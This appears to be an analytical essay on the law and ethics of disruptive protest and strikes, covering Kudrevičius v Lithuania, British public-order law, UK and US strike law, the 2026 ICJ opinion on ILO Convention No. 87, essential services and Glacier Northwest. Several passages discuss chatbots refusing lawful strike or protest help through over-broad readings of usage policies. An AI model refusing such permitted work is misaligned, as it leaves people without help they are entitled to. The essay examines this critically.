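Responsibility is also hard to assign. *The Missing Condition in John Rawls' "The Justification of Civil Disobedience"*, an essay from a student law review, imagines protesters who object to carbon emissions and block the entrances of a small burger chain. It concludes that they act wrongly even if the government changes its policy as a result, because they impose excessive costs on a few people who weren't liable for them. A defender of targeting could agree that the chain is a bad target, but would then have to say how large a contribution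 to emissions makes a business a good one. Lim (2023), in *The Legitimate Targets of Political Resistance*, observes that philosophers have paid little attention to who may be targeted, and that people often leave the matter to activists as a question of strategy.

Another difficulty is that nobody has authorised the activists to distribute burdens. A tax also makes people pay for the common good against their will, but an elected legislature sets it and taxpayers can appeal. The fairness argument also works only if the protesters are right about the injustice, so a company that doesn't want to judge causes can't use all of it. The company could still consider whether the people delayed have any connection with the dispute, a question of fact that judges have considered without deciding who was right.

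### Two days on three Lithuanian highways

The leading European case on deliberate roadblocks arose from protests by Lithuanian farmers in the spring of 2003 over falling prices for their products and a lack of state subsidies. EFHR's *Case of Kudrevičius and Others v. Lithuania*, a case summary, records that the authorities gave the farmers permits for peaceful assemblies in selected places. Starting on 21 May, the farmers, some with tractors, blocked three main roads for about two days. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch*, the protest was peaceful and the farmers let emergency vehicles and passenger cars through. They left after reaching a settlement with the government, so the blockade seems to have worked as a way of applying pressure.

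Prosecutors then charged five of them with rioting. The courts sentenced each to 60 days in custody, suspended for a year, during which they needed permission to leave home for more than seven days. The farmers complained to the European Court of Human Rights under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects peaceful assembly. In 2013 a Chamber, one of the Court's smaller panels, ruled for them, by four votes to three according to Lexploria. The government asked for a rehearing, and in *Case of Kudrevičius and Others v. Lithuania* (2015) the Court's seventeen-judge Grand Chamber held unanimously that Lithuania had not violated Article 11.

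The Grand Chamber accepted that Article 11 covered the farmers, because they had neither used violence nor called for it. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 37 on peaceful assembly likewise does not treat disruption alone as violence. The judges also accepted that any demonstration in a public place causes some disruption, which the authorities must tolerate to a degree. But the farmers had meant to stop traffic, rather than stopping it as a side effect of a meeting held by the road. The judges held that deliberately obstructing traffic to seriously disrupt other people's activities is "not at the core" of the freedom Article 11 protects. The state may punish demonstrators, even under the criminal law, if they deliberately cause much more disruption than an ordinary assembly would.

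Several facts weighed against the farmers. They could have continued protesting where they had permits, and they ignored police orders to clear the road. The carriers and motorists they held up had no direct connection to farm product prices or to the government's failure to address them. The police, for their part, had shown considerable tolerance, and the sentences were light.

Rutter and Rayée (2015), law students at Ghent University, argued that applying the Court's principles generally would weaken the protection of assembly. Their argument has some merit, because King thought direct action in Birmingham was effective because it deliberately created a crisis, and deliberate disruption is what counted against the farmers in Strasbourg. However, the Court still gave intentional disruption some protection, though at a lower level, and accepted light penalties for a two-day blockade. It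 did not decide whether a long prison sentence for blocking a road for ten minutes would be acceptable.

A two-hour delay is the same for a driver whether the cause is a procession or a sit-in, so it may seem odd to give intent so much weight. One explanation is that intent is evidence of how large the disruption will be. A procession moves on when the last marchers have passed, while people who want to stop traffic can choose the busiest junction and stay as long as they like.

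### What "serious" means in Britain

In England and Wales, the dispute has been about how much disruption justifies police restrictions on a protest. Under the Public Order Act 1986, the police can impose conditions on a march or an assembly, such as a different route or an earlier finish, if a senior officer reasonably believes it could cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". In June 2023 the Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, made regulations that redefined serious disruption, in typical cases, as anything "more than minor". JURIST's *UK court of appeal confirms anti-protest law is unlawful* notes that she did so after the House of Lords rejected similar provisions.

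The two thresholds are far apart. A permitted march that closes a high street for a couple of hours on a Saturday causes shopkeepers more than minor disruption, though few people would call the disruption serious. Under the regulations, the police could have imposed conditions on a large share of ordinary marches, including the residents' march.

The campaign group Liberty challenged the regulations, and the High Court quashed them in May 2024. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that Liberty's supporters urged the Labour government elected that July to accept the ruling, but ministers continued the appeal. They lost in the Court of Appeal in *Liberty v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). Parliament had empowered ministers to define "serious disruption", but the three judges held that any definition had to fall within the phrase's natural range of meanings. They reasoned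 that "serious" implies a relatively high threshold and "more than minor" a relatively low one, so the Home Secretary had exceeded the power. They also cited the fundamental importance of the right to protest. They rejected Liberty's other argument, which the High Court had accepted, that a Home Secretary who sought the views of police bodies also had to consult someone representing protesters.

The Court of Appeal restored the 1986 Act's original wording, and Liberty (2025) called on the government to review every arrest made under the regulations. The judgment did not affect the Public Order Act 2023, which has its own definition. Under section 34, people suffer serious disruption if, for example, a physical obstruction hinders their day-to-day activities to more than a minor degree. Parliament can define its terms as it likes, although ministers must stay within the ordinary meaning of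 the words Parliament uses. "Serious disruption" therefore has a high threshold when the police set conditions for a march and a much lower one when prosecutors charge somebody under the 2023 Act.

The offences in that Act respond to particular tactics. The Home Office's *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Public Order Act 2023* (2026) describes the offence of locking on, in which people attach themselves to each other, to an object or to the ground. The act is an offence if it causes, or is capable of causing, serious disruption to two or more people or to an organisation, and if the person intends this or is reckless about it. A defendant can plead a reasonable excuse, and the maximum sentence is six months. Other offences cover tunnelling, obstructing major transport works and interfering with key national infrastructure. For the last two, it is also a defence that the person acted wholly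 or mainly in a trade dispute.

From May 2023 to the end of 2025, the police forces that sent the Home Office figures made 852 arrests and brought 358 charges under the Act. Both numbers fell every year, and arrests dropped from 395 in the last eight months of 2023 to 161 in the whole of 2025. The figures can't show whether the Act deterred disruptive protest or the campaigns that prompted it ended. Arrests were also uneven across forces, with the Metropolitan Police in London making 355 of the 362 arrests for interfering with infrastructure in 2023.

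Parliament changed the rules for marches and assemblies again in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Since 29 June 2026, a senior officer who assesses a protest under the 1986 Act must take account of *cumulative disruption*, the combined effect of that protest and others in the same area, past, present or planned. The protests need not have the same organisers or participants, and the officer decides how large the area is. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the police must consider the pattern, frequency and duration of protests, because several that are "each lawful in isolation" can together cause prolonged disruption. It adds that any conditions must be necessary and proportionate, and that the change does not affect how the police approach picketing.

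Suppose ten different groups march down the same high street on ten Saturdays and close it for two hours each time. Each shopkeeper loses twenty hours of trade. Scanlon's objection to adding up small losses doesn't apply, because the same people bear all of these losses and each can object to the full twenty hours. In that respect the new duty makes sense. But the tenth group has caused no more disruption than the first, and it may have to accept a shorter route because of nine marches it had no part in.

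Human Rights Watch, in *UK* (2026), questions whether the police needed the power. On 16 May, before it was in force, tens of thousands of people from opposing political sides marched through central London in two separate, largely peaceful demonstrations. That doesn't quite settle whether the power was needed, because the duty concerns how much protests disrupt an area over time, and peaceful marches can close the same streets every week.

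Others complain that the law is vague. Big Brother Watch's *Independent Review of Public Order and Hate Crime Legislation* (2025) argues that unclear wording has in practice lowered the threshold for restricting speech. In *Written evidence submitted by the Network for Police Monitoring Lawyers Group*, solicitors and barristers who defend protesters find it hard to think of any protest activity, however peaceful, that carries no risk of arrest. They have an interest in saying so, but their difficulty is understandable when a single phrase has two thresholds. The law may change again. Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor, gave ministers an independent review of it on 29 May 2026, but the Free Speech Union's *Major policing reforms delayed until Autumn as Labour changes its leader* (2026) reported in July that ministers had delayed publishing the review.

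### Duration, intent, alternatives and the people affected

The judges in Strasbourg and the legislators in London used much the same facts to grade disruption, but gave them different weight.

| | *Kudrevičius* | Conditions on marches and assemblies (1986 Act, as amended) | Locking on (2023 Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About two days | Relevant, together with other protests in the area | No minimum |
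| Intent | Central: the farmers meant to stop traffic | Not required; a likely result is enough | Intent or recklessness |
| Alternatives | The farmers had permits for other places | Not in the disruption test, but relevant to whether conditions are necessary | Not in the definition; may bear on a reasonable excuse |
| People affected | Road users with no direct link to the dispute | "The life of the community" | Two people, or one organisation |

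Protesters may have alternatives, such as a permitted site or a meeting with the minister, and so may the people they hold up, such as a parallel street. A sit-in can be the campaigners' last resort and still trap drivers who have no other way home. The number of people affected matters, and so does their connection with the dispute. Delaying forty directors on their way to a meeting about the policy is easier to justify than delaying forty patients for the same length of time.

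A campaign group that asks a chatbot to plan a road sit-in has revealed its intent and its lack of a permit, but little else. The sit-in might be a fifteen-minute protest outside a ministry after two years of unanswered letters, with a clear street round the corner, or it might be an open-ended blockade of the only road to a hospital. To tell these apart, the chatbot could ask how long the group plans to stay and which road it has chosen.

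## Strikes and intended economic loss

The Lithuanian farmers' intention to stop traffic counted against them in Strasbourg. Strikers also intend the losses they cause, yet most democracies protect them. Suppose the bus company in the bus-strike request employs 200 drivers at £120 a day and takes £60,000 a day in fares. It has refused each driver a rise of £2,000 a year, which would cost it £400,000 a year in total. If every driver stays at home, the company loses the fares but saves £24,000 in wages, so it is £36,000 a day worse off. After eleven days the strike has cost it nearly as much as the first year of the rise, and this loss is the only reason the strike puts pressure on it. Each driver has lost £1,320 in pay.

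A rule against "economic harm", read literally, would therefore cover the drivers' plan. OpenAI's usage policy of March 2023, for example, prohibited "activity that has high risk of economic harm", and its examples included multi-level marketing, gambling and payday lending. A strike fits the general wording but doesn't resemble these examples.

### Why British unions need an immunity

By the end of the nineteenth century, English judges had accepted that a business may deliberately ruin a rival by lawful means. In *Mogul Steamship v McGregor, Gow* (1892), the House of Lords held that shipowners had done nothing unlawful by cutting their rates to drive a competitor out of the China tea trade. Mill had reached much the same conclusion about competition. In *Allen v Flood* (1898), the Lords took a similar view of Allen, a union official who had told a shipyard that its ironworkers would leave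 unless it got rid of two shipwrights. The shipyard lawfully did so, and the Lords held that Allen wasn't liable to the shipwrights, even if he had acted out of malice.

However, strikes usually involve unlawful means. A worker who stops work normally breaks a contract of employment, and anyone who persuades the worker to do so commits the tort of inducing a breach of contract, which goes back to *Lumley v Gye* (1853). In that case, one theatre manager lured away a singer under contract to another. Lawyers group this tort with conspiracy, intimidation and causing loss by unlawful means as the *economic torts*, which protect people against deliberate interference with their business. A strike organiser could easily commit several at once. In the *Taff Vale* case of 1901, the Lords allowed a railway company to sue the union itself, which meant that any large strike could bankrupt the union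 that called it. The union in that case had to pay £23,000 in damages as well as legal costs.

Parliament responded with the Trade Disputes Act 1906, which barred claims for certain economic torts against people who acted "in contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute" but didn't create a right to strike. Section 219 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 now provides this immunity, with conditions. The union must hold a ballot and give the employer notice, and it loses the immunity if it calls a strike among workers whose own employer isn't part of the dispute. A union that fails to meet a condition may face an injunction or a claim for damages. The bus drivers' union has served its notice, but the request doesn't mention a ballot.

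An immunity stops the employer from suing but doesn't make the conduct lawful. A British driver on an official strike still breaks a contract and loses pay, though the driver has some legal protection against dismissal. It is unclear whether this counts as "illegal activity" under a usage policy. The strike isn't a crime, and the organisers are safe from a lawsuit if they follow the procedure, but a reviewer who looked only for broken legal obligations would find one in almost every strike.

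### Economic weapons in American law

In Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, the US Congress gave employees the right to organise, to bargain collectively and to engage in "other concerted activities" for their mutual aid or protection. Section 13 bars reading the Act as diminishing the right to strike, except where the Act specifically provides otherwise. The Act excludes farm workers and government employees, among others, so drivers employed by a city depend on state law, and most states prohibit strikes by public employees.

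Workers don't need a union to have this right. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven non-union workers were dismissed after walking out of a machine shop on a cold day when the furnace had failed. The Supreme Court held that the Act protected them. This ruling helps the nurses, at least if they work for a private hospital, because a walkout over staffing levels is also a protest about working conditions.

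The Supreme Court explained the role of economic pressure in this system in *NLRB v. Insurance Agents' International Union* (1960). The union was negotiating a new contract for agents who sold policies for Prudential. During the talks, the agents kept working but refused for a time to seek new business, turned up late, skipped meetings, ignored reporting procedures and asked policyholders to sign petitions. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, accepted that the union's negotiators wanted an agreement, but ruled that the union was failing to bargain in good faith because it harassed the employer in this way.

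The Court disagreed. Justice William Brennan wrote that economic weapons, and their occasional use, are "part and parcel of the system" that Congress had set up. Each side bargains knowing what the other could do if the talks fail, so a side can apply pressure and still sincerely want to settle. Brennan also thought that if the Board could condemn tactics it found unseemly, it would be deciding how much power each side should have, which Congress hadn't asked it to do. An AI company that helped with some lawful forms of industrial pressure but declined others as too damaging would be making the same kind of decision about each side's power.

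But the Court assumed that Prudential could have dismissed the agents for their tactics, which the Act neither prohibited nor protected.

### Protected, unprotected and prohibited action

American labour law therefore needs three classes of industrial action. Employers may not dismiss workers for *protected* action, such as an ordinary strike for higher wages, but since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) they have been free to hire permanent replacements, leaving the strikers to wait for vacancies. Strikers must take reasonable precautions against sudden damage to the employer's property, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Glacier Northwest* (2023).

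An employer may dismiss workers for *unprotected* action. The standard example is the sit-down strike, in which workers stop work and stay inside the plant so that nobody else can run it. In February 1937, about 95 employees of the Fansteel Metallurgical Corporation, near Chicago, occupied two of its main buildings for nine days, until the sheriff's men drove them out. Fansteel had broken the Act by refusing to bargain with the union and planting a spy in it, and the Board ordered the company to take the strikers back. In *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), the Supreme Court overturned that part of the order. It held that the company's violations didn't entitle the workers to seize its property, and that the company could dismiss them for doing so.

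*Prohibited* action is action that the Act itself forbids. The main example is the secondary boycott, in which a union pressures a neutral company to stop dealing with the employer in the dispute. In a 1951 Supreme Court case, building unions in Denver had picketed a construction site because the main contractor had hired a non-union electrical firm. The contractor ordered the electricians off the job. The Court held that the unions had broken the law because their real dispute was with the electrical firm and they had struck the contractor to put pressure on that firm.

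| | Wage strike | Sit-down strike | Secondary boycott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Protected | Unprotected | Prohibited |
| May the employer dismiss participants? | No, but it may permanently replace them | Yes | Yes |
| Does the Act forbid it? | No | No, but trespass law does | Yes; the Board can seek an injunction and injured firms can sue |

A sit-down strike is also a trespass, so the Prudential agents are a clearer example of action that is unprotected but legal. If a reviewer has only two labels, "allowed" and "banned", neither fits their campaign well. If the reviewer treats it like a wage strike, a chatbot may write the plan without mentioning that they could all be sacked for it. If the reviewer treats it like a secondary boycott, the chatbot will refuse to help with something the Act doesn't forbid. A competent labour lawyer would explain the risk and let the agents decide whether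 to take it.

Whether an employer may dismiss somebody is also a separate question from whether an outsider should help them. The rules on unprotected action determine who bears the consequences when a tactic goes wrong, and a tactic can be unprotected without endangering anybody else.

Requests often omit the facts that determine which class a strike falls into. A wage strike usually loses its protection if the union has signed a contract promising not to strike, and a series of short stoppages may be unprotected even where a single long strike would be protected. The nurses' leaflet is addressed to colleagues, but a union that asked a laundry firm's staff to strike until the firm dropped the hospital as a customer could be organising a secondary boycott.

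The law on strikes also differs between countries. When Swedish mechanics went on strike against Tesla in October 2023, dockworkers stopped unloading its cars and postal workers stopped delivering its number plates. Such sympathy action is generally lawful in Sweden. A model trained on American rules might decline to help a Swedish union plan it. If the model were trained on Swedish rules, it might help an American union break the law.

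### The World Court on the right to strike

On 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave its opinion on whether Convention No. 87 of the International Labour Organization (ILO) protects strikes. The ILO is a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote. The convention, a 1948 treaty, guarantees workers and employers the freedom to organise but doesn't mention strikes. According to Novitz and Hendy (2026), in *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards*, 158 countries have ratified it. The United States hasn't (PBS, *International Court of Justice says workers' right to strike is protected*).

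The ILO's supervisory committees came to interpret the Convention as including a right to strike. The Committee of Experts mentioned this possibility in 1959 and adopted the interpretation in 1992. Employers' representatives had been challenging it since 1989, and in 2012 the dispute stopped another committee from examining any country's breaches of labour standards. In November 2023, the ILO's Governing Body asked the Court to settle the matter.

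In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the International Court of Justice held by ten votes to four that the Convention protects the right to strike. The Court started from the principle that a treaty can cover something it doesn't name. Article 3 gives workers' organisations the right to organise their "activities", and Article 10 defines these organisations by their purpose of furthering and defending workers' interests. The Court defined a strike as a temporary stoppage or slowdown that groups of workers deliberately carry out to enforce or resist demands, or to express or support grievances, and concluded that striking can be one of the "activities" in Article 3. It also thought this fitted the Convention's purpose, because strikes are one of the main tools workers have for improving their conditions.

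The Court then looked for support elsewhere. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights expressly protects the right to strike, and all but eight of the Convention's parties have joined it. Four countries had joined neither that covenant nor its counterpart on civil and political rights, so the Court examined their conduct. Three had made statements to the ILO that suggested they accepted the right. The fourth, Saint Lucia, had never objected, and the Court took this as a sign of acceptance too. The records of the Convention's drafting were inconclusive, but the Court gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's committees.

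The definition includes slowdowns, so it covers more than the strikes that American law protects. But the Court expressly did not decide the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right. That leaves open whether a state may require ballots and notice, ban secondary action, let employers dismiss sit-down strikers or restrict strikes in essential services. An early draft of the ILO's request also included a question about whether the Committee of Experts could specify such limits, but the Governing Body removed it before the vote and the judges declined to bring it back. Mishra (2026) points out in *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* that the opinion isn't binding, though it carries legal and political weight.

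Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud dissented. According to Mishra, Peter Tomka read the Convention as protecting the formation, autonomy and internal administration of organisations, but not any particular form of economic action. Xue Hanqin called the majority's reasoning "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". Julia Emtseva, a law professor at HEC Paris, explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026) that Tomka also relied on the drafting history, in which several governments had treated the right to strike as irrelevant to the proposed Convention. He accused the majority of "cherry-picking" from the record.

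The drafting history is probably the dissenters' best evidence. The word "activities" doesn't settle much by itself, since it could cover almost anything a union does. The majority's case depends more on what unions are for. As Judge Sarah Cleveland put it in a separate declaration: "Workers do not form organizations to play cards." An organisation that is allowed to make demands but never to back them up can't do much to defend its members' interests. That is a good reason to read the Convention broadly, although a government that signed it believing strikes were a separate subject could fairly complain.

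The Court's reasoning is weakest on the other treaties. In Völkerrechtsblog's *(Un)Common Understandings* (2026), Julius Nippert and Simon Geiersbach report that Ronny Abraham found this part circular and that Mahmoud Hmoud feared it would bind states indirectly against their will. Even Georg Nolte, who voted with the majority, doubted that silence alone could show a common understanding. Nippert and Geiersbach defend the inference from Saint Lucia's silence because the country had decades to object. They are more critical of the Court for relying on what UN committees had written about the two covenants, with little interpretation of its own. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome but wanted an argument based more firmly on the consent of states. These are real faults, but the Court had drawn its conclusion from the Convention's text and purpose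 before it turned to the other treaties.

Emtseva argues, more practically, that a right without defined conditions gives workers no meaningful protection. She thinks the employers' main objection was always about who may define the right. IOE's *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*, which followed the 2023 referral, supports her view. In it, the employers' international organisation acknowledges a right to strike but wants the ILO's annual conference, where employers have a vote, to set the limits. So the two sides disagree less about whether workers may strike than about when. Canadian unions are already using the opinion in a similar argument. In *Canada’s unions helped secure a historic ICJ ruling* (2026), published the day after the ruling, the Canadian Labour Congress warned against weakening the country's labour code. Its *World Day for Decent Work* (2026) shows that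 it was still campaigning in October against federal proposals to restrict strikes.

### Striking as resistance to oppression

The American political theorist Alex Gourevitch thinks strikers are sometimes justified in breaking the law. *The Right to Strike: A Radical View* (2018) starts from the problem that the workers with the most to complain about are often the easiest to replace. If hotel cleaners walk out and stand outside without blocking anyone, the hotel can hire other cleaners within days. To have a reasonable chance of winning, the strikers may need to keep the replacements out with a mass picket or occupy the building, as the Fansteel workers did. But these tactics interfere with the owner's property and with the replacements' freedom to take a job, so somebody has to decide which right takes priority.

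For Gourevitch, that depends on why there is a right to strike. Liberal accounts derive it from freedoms that everybody has, such as the freedom to associate and the freedom to stop working for someone. A right based on those freedoms can't easily override the same freedoms in other people. It also doesn't explain how strikers, unlike people who quit, can refuse to do their jobs and still claim that the jobs are theirs, a puzzle Gourevitch had raised in an earlier article. Social democratic accounts treat the strike as a way of making bargaining fairer. This explains why strikers should keep their jobs, but it makes the right to strike part of a bargaining system whose rules the legislature can set.

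Gourevitch instead defends the right to strike as a right to resist oppression. Most people own too little to live without a wage, so they have to work for some employer and obey managers with wide discretion over them. The state upholds this arrangement by enforcing property rights and contracts. Gourevitch concludes that the right to strike takes priority over those economic liberties because they are part of what oppresses the workers, so an owner can't defeat the strikers' claim just by citing a property right. The argument covers some coercive and illegal tactics, but not others, such as beating up a replacement worker.

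Friedrich Hayek had argued the opposite in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He accepted that workers may withhold their labour together, but thought that union coercion falls mainly on other workers, and wanted the law to stop mass picketing. Replacement workers are the hardest case for Gourevitch. Someone who has been unemployed for a year and is turned away by a picket line may be worse off than anyone on it, and needs a wage just as much. Gourevitch can reply that employers keep wages low by setting such people against each other, and that they would all gain if strikes succeeded. That may be true of workers as a group, but the person turned away still goes without the wage.

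The radical view also makes a tactic's legitimacy depend on who is using it. Airline pilots are hard to replace and can win a lawful strike, so they have little need to occupy a hangar, while the hotel cleaners might be justified in occupying the lobby. That seems right if the labour market is oppressive in the way Gourevitch describes, but people disagree deeply about whether it is. A company that wants to stay out of that argument can help with the bus strike without adopting the radical view, since the liberal and social democratic accounts also support a lawful strike. Gourevitch and the liberals disagree mostly about mass pickets and occupations.

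### Passengers, patients and parents

Strikes also hurt people who are neither employers nor replacement workers. In a private company this is largely a side effect, because the pressure comes from lost sales. Public services often work differently. If a council ran free buses, a strike would cost it no fares and save it £24,000 a day in wages, so it would have no financial reason to settle. The pressure would have to come from angry passengers, many of whom can't afford a car and don't fit Gourevitch's description of oppressors.

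The employer in such a strike also answers to voters, so the objection that pressure bypasses democracy applies again. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had signed the National Labor Relations Act, shared this objection. In a 1937 letter he called strikes by government employees "unthinkable and intolerable" because they aimed to paralyse the government until it met the strikers' demands.

One reply is that passengers have a claim on the bus service, not on any particular driver's labour. If all 200 drivers resigned at once, the passengers would be stranded for longer, and few people would think the drivers had wronged them. It would be odd, then, if the drivers did wrong by stopping for a week and offering to come back. The reply is weaker for nurses who walk out mid-shift, because they have already taken responsibility for particular patients.

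Defenders of public-sector strikes can add that the council could end the strike by paying more, just as the drivers could end it by accepting less. Blaming only the drivers for stranded passengers therefore assumes that the council's offer was fair. And if other people's dependence on a service were enough to remove the right to strike, the workers people depend on most, such as bus drivers, would have the least power to improve their pay.

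Voters elect a council to run the buses, but they rarely vote on drivers' rotas or pay. On those matters the council acts much like any other employer, and it can still refuse the drivers' demands after a strike. The objection that strikes undermine democracy has more force when public employees strike to overturn a policy that councillors campaigned on.

Passengers still lose out under all of these replies, and unions sometimes try to avoid this. In 2018, bus drivers in the Japanese city of Okayama kept driving but refused to take fares, so their employer lost revenue while passengers rode free. Private-sector drivers who did this in the United States could probably be dismissed, because the National Labor Relations Board generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work while refusing part of the job. They would be protected if they stayed home, even though passengers would then have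 no bus.

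## Stopping essential services and critical infrastructure

Most passengers lose time and money when bus drivers strike, but patients could die within minutes if every nurse on an intensive-care ward stopped work at once. Labour law addresses this difference through the category of *essential services*, in which a government may restrict or ban strikes. The International Court of Justice left open the conditions of the right to strike in 2026, so the most detailed guidance still comes from the ILO's committees.

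### The ILO's test

The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association, set up in 1951, examines complaints that a country has violated union rights. IOE, the employers' organisation, describes it as tripartite, meaning that governments, employers and unions all take part in its decisions. The 2006 edition of the ILO's *Freedom of Association*, a digest of those decisions, defines essential services in the strict sense as those whose interruption would "endanger the life, personal safety or health" of all or part of the population. A government may ban a strike on this ground only if there is a "clear and imminent threat" of such harm.

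The Committee accepts hospitals, electricity, water, telephones, fire-fighting, the police, the armed forces, prisons and air traffic control as essential. It does not accept transport in general, and it excludes railways, metropolitan transport, airline pilots, ports, fuel, banking, the post, refuse collection and teaching.

The test is strict enough that the Committee lists fuel distribution as non-essential, even though a strike by fuel drivers could halt much of an economy in a fortnight. The Committee accepts that damage to trade may be regrettable but holds that it doesn't make a service essential. If it did, governments could ban many legitimate strikes, since nearly all of them interfere with trade.

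The different treatment of pilots and air traffic controllers shows how the test works. When pilots stay at home, the planes stay on the ground and nobody gets hurt, but controllers who stop in the middle of a shift do so while planes are in the air. The Committee applies the same rule when controllers work slowly or call in sick together, because that can be just as dangerous. The reasoning is weaker for a strike announced a month ahead, since airlines could cancel the flights. ITF, an international federation of transport unions, complains that many countries ban all industrial action by controllers, including some that call themselves democratic.

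A list of sectors is therefore only a rough guide to danger, and the ILO's committees partly recognise this. Hospitals are essential, but hospital gardeners should keep the right to strike. In the ILO's *Freedom of Association and Collective Bargaining* (1994), the Committee of Experts, a separate body of lawyers, wrote that the nature of the tasks matters more than whether the employer is public or private. Some entries are still hard to reconcile with the definition. School meals count as essential, but the supply and distribution of food, on which far more people depend, do not.

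Governments may also restrict strikes by public servants who exercise state authority, such as court officials and customs officers, even if the strike would endanger nobody. So a legal ban on a strike doesn't prove that the strike is dangerous.

According to the ILO, a government that bans a strike in an essential service should give the workers impartial and speedy arbitration in return, with awards that bind both sides. An AI company that declines to help nurses organise a strike doesn't offer them arbitration, but it also doesn't prevent them from striking.

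### Minimum service

Danger also depends on how long a stoppage lasts. Uncollected rubbish is unpleasant after three days, but after six weeks in summer it can spread disease. The Committee therefore holds that services that aren't normally essential, such as refuse collection, can become essential if a strike lasts long enough or spreads widely enough.

A government can often deal with such risks without banning the strike by requiring a *minimum service*, in which part of the normal work continues while most workers are out. A minimum safety service keeps enough staff at work to prevent accidents and protect machinery. A minimum operational service meets the public's basic needs. The Committee allows governments to require one in essential services, in other services where a long or extensive strike could cause an acute national crisis, and in public services of fundamental importance.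 The operational service should cover only what is strictly necessary, and the union should have a say in defining it.

The union's say matters because a minimum service also protects the employer. A full strike leaves the bus company in the earlier example £36,000 a day worse off. Suppose that the authorities require 60 of its 200 drivers to keep the busiest routes running, and that those routes bring in half the fares. The company then loses £30,000 in fares and saves £16,800 in wages:

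$$£30{,}000 - £16{,}800 = £13{,}200 \text{ a day}$$

The strike would now need thirty days to cost the company what a full strike costs it in eleven. A generous minimum service can therefore leave workers with a right to strike that puts little pressure on anyone. The Italian union USB took a complaint of this kind to the Council of Europe, arguing that Italy's rules on minimum services, notice and compulsory conciliation were so burdensome that they undermined the strike's power to deter.

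### Ten days' notice in American hospitals

The United States regulates strikes in private hospitals mainly by requiring notice. In 1974 Congress extended the National Labor Relations Act to nonprofit hospitals and added section 8(g), which requires a union to give a health-care institution at least ten days' written notice of the date and time of a strike or picket. The union must also notify the federal mediation service. The hospital can use the ten days to postpone operations, transfer patients and hire temporary nurses, while the mediators try to settle the dispute.

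The rule is strict about timing. In 2003 the National Labor Relations Board upheld the dismissal of nurses at a Minnesota clinic who had walked out four hours later than their union's notice said. But section 8(g) binds unions, and the Board has held that it doesn't apply to employees without one. The nurses who want a leaflet haven't said whether they have a union, so they might have to wait ten days or might be free to walk out tomorrow.

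Giving notice of a strike doesn't remove the danger. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) examined nurses' strikes in New York State between 1984 and 2004, when the notice rule was already in force. The in-hospital death rate was about 18% higher among patients admitted during a strike. If 20 of every 1,000 patients normally die in a hospital, that is between three and four more deaths per 1,000. Hospitals that hired replacements did no better than those that didn't.

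However, the nurses in the example are protesting about staffing, which also affects how many patients die. Linda Aiken and colleagues (2002) found that in Pennsylvania hospitals, each additional surgical patient per nurse was associated with a 7% increase in the odds of a patient dying within 30 days. A short strike that won better staffing could prevent more deaths than it caused, though nobody can promise this to the patients on the ward that week. That possibility is at least a reason to ask about emergency cover before deciding that the leaflet is too dangerous to write.

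### Wet concrete

Outside health care, American unions generally don't have to announce the day of a strike, so a walkout can interrupt a process halfway through. That happened in August 2017 at Glacier Northwest, a concrete company in Washington State. Ready-mixed concrete hardens quickly and can ruin a truck if it hardens inside the drum. The drivers' contract had expired, and their union, a local branch of the Teamsters, called a strike while the company was mixing and loading large amounts of concrete.

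At least 16 drivers came back with full trucks, according to the case summary by Midpage, a legal research service. Some asked managers what to do, but at least nine left without telling anyone. The managers couldn't dump the concrete at random because that would have created an environmental hazard, according to Littler's *Supreme Court Holds Employers Can Sue for Strike Damages*. They emptied the trucks in time to save them, but all the concrete set and became worthless.

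Glacier sued the union for destroying its property. Federal law normally blocks such a claim in a state court if the Act arguably protects the strike. According to SCOTUSblog's *Glacier Northwest, Inc. v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters*, the Supreme Court ruled eight to one on 1 June 2023 that Glacier's claim could go ahead. Strikers must take reasonable precautions to protect the employer's property from "foreseeable, aggravated, and imminent" danger, as quoted by JD Supra. The union pointed out that the drivers had brought the trucks back. Justice Amy Coney Barrett replied that "refraining from stealing an employer's vehicles" didn't show that they had taken reasonable precautions to protect the trucks, the Associated Press reported.

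The loss of the concrete was a harder question, because strikes often spoil goods, and the Board had protected strikers whose employers lost milk or cheese as a result. Barrett distinguished those cases because Glacier only mixed concrete when a truck was ready to take it. By turning up as if they meant to deliver it, the drivers had caused the company to make the product that their strike then destroyed. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the courts should have left the matter to the Board, which had the expertise and was already considering the case. She also objected that workers don't have to keep working until a stoppage wouldn't hurt their employer.

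The Court had to take Glacier's account as true at that stage, so it didn't decide that the union was liable. JD Supra calls the decision very fact-specific, while Block, in *Supreme Court rules against union over strike liability*, describes it as a new definition of the limits on the right to strike. Both descriptions are fair, because few industries make a product that can wreck a truck within hours, but the duty to take precautions applies to strikers in every industry.

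A strike can lose its protection without threatening anyone's life. In Glacier, the danger was to trucks, and the drivers were faulted for how they stopped work. A bus driver who returns to the depot and parks before joining the picket has taken reasonable precautions, but one who abandons the bus on a level crossing has not. A chatbot could help a union take such precautions, for example by planning a strike to start between shifts.

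### Anthropic's clause on critical infrastructure

AI companies' infrastructure rules are aimed more at saboteurs and hackers than at strikers, but some of the wording covers strikers too. Anthropic prohibits using its products to facilitate the "destruction or disruption" of critical infrastructure. The archived June 2024 version of its policy lists power grids, water treatment facilities, telecommunication networks and air traffic control systems as examples. The current version drops air traffic control systems and names medical devices, emergency services and transportation systems.

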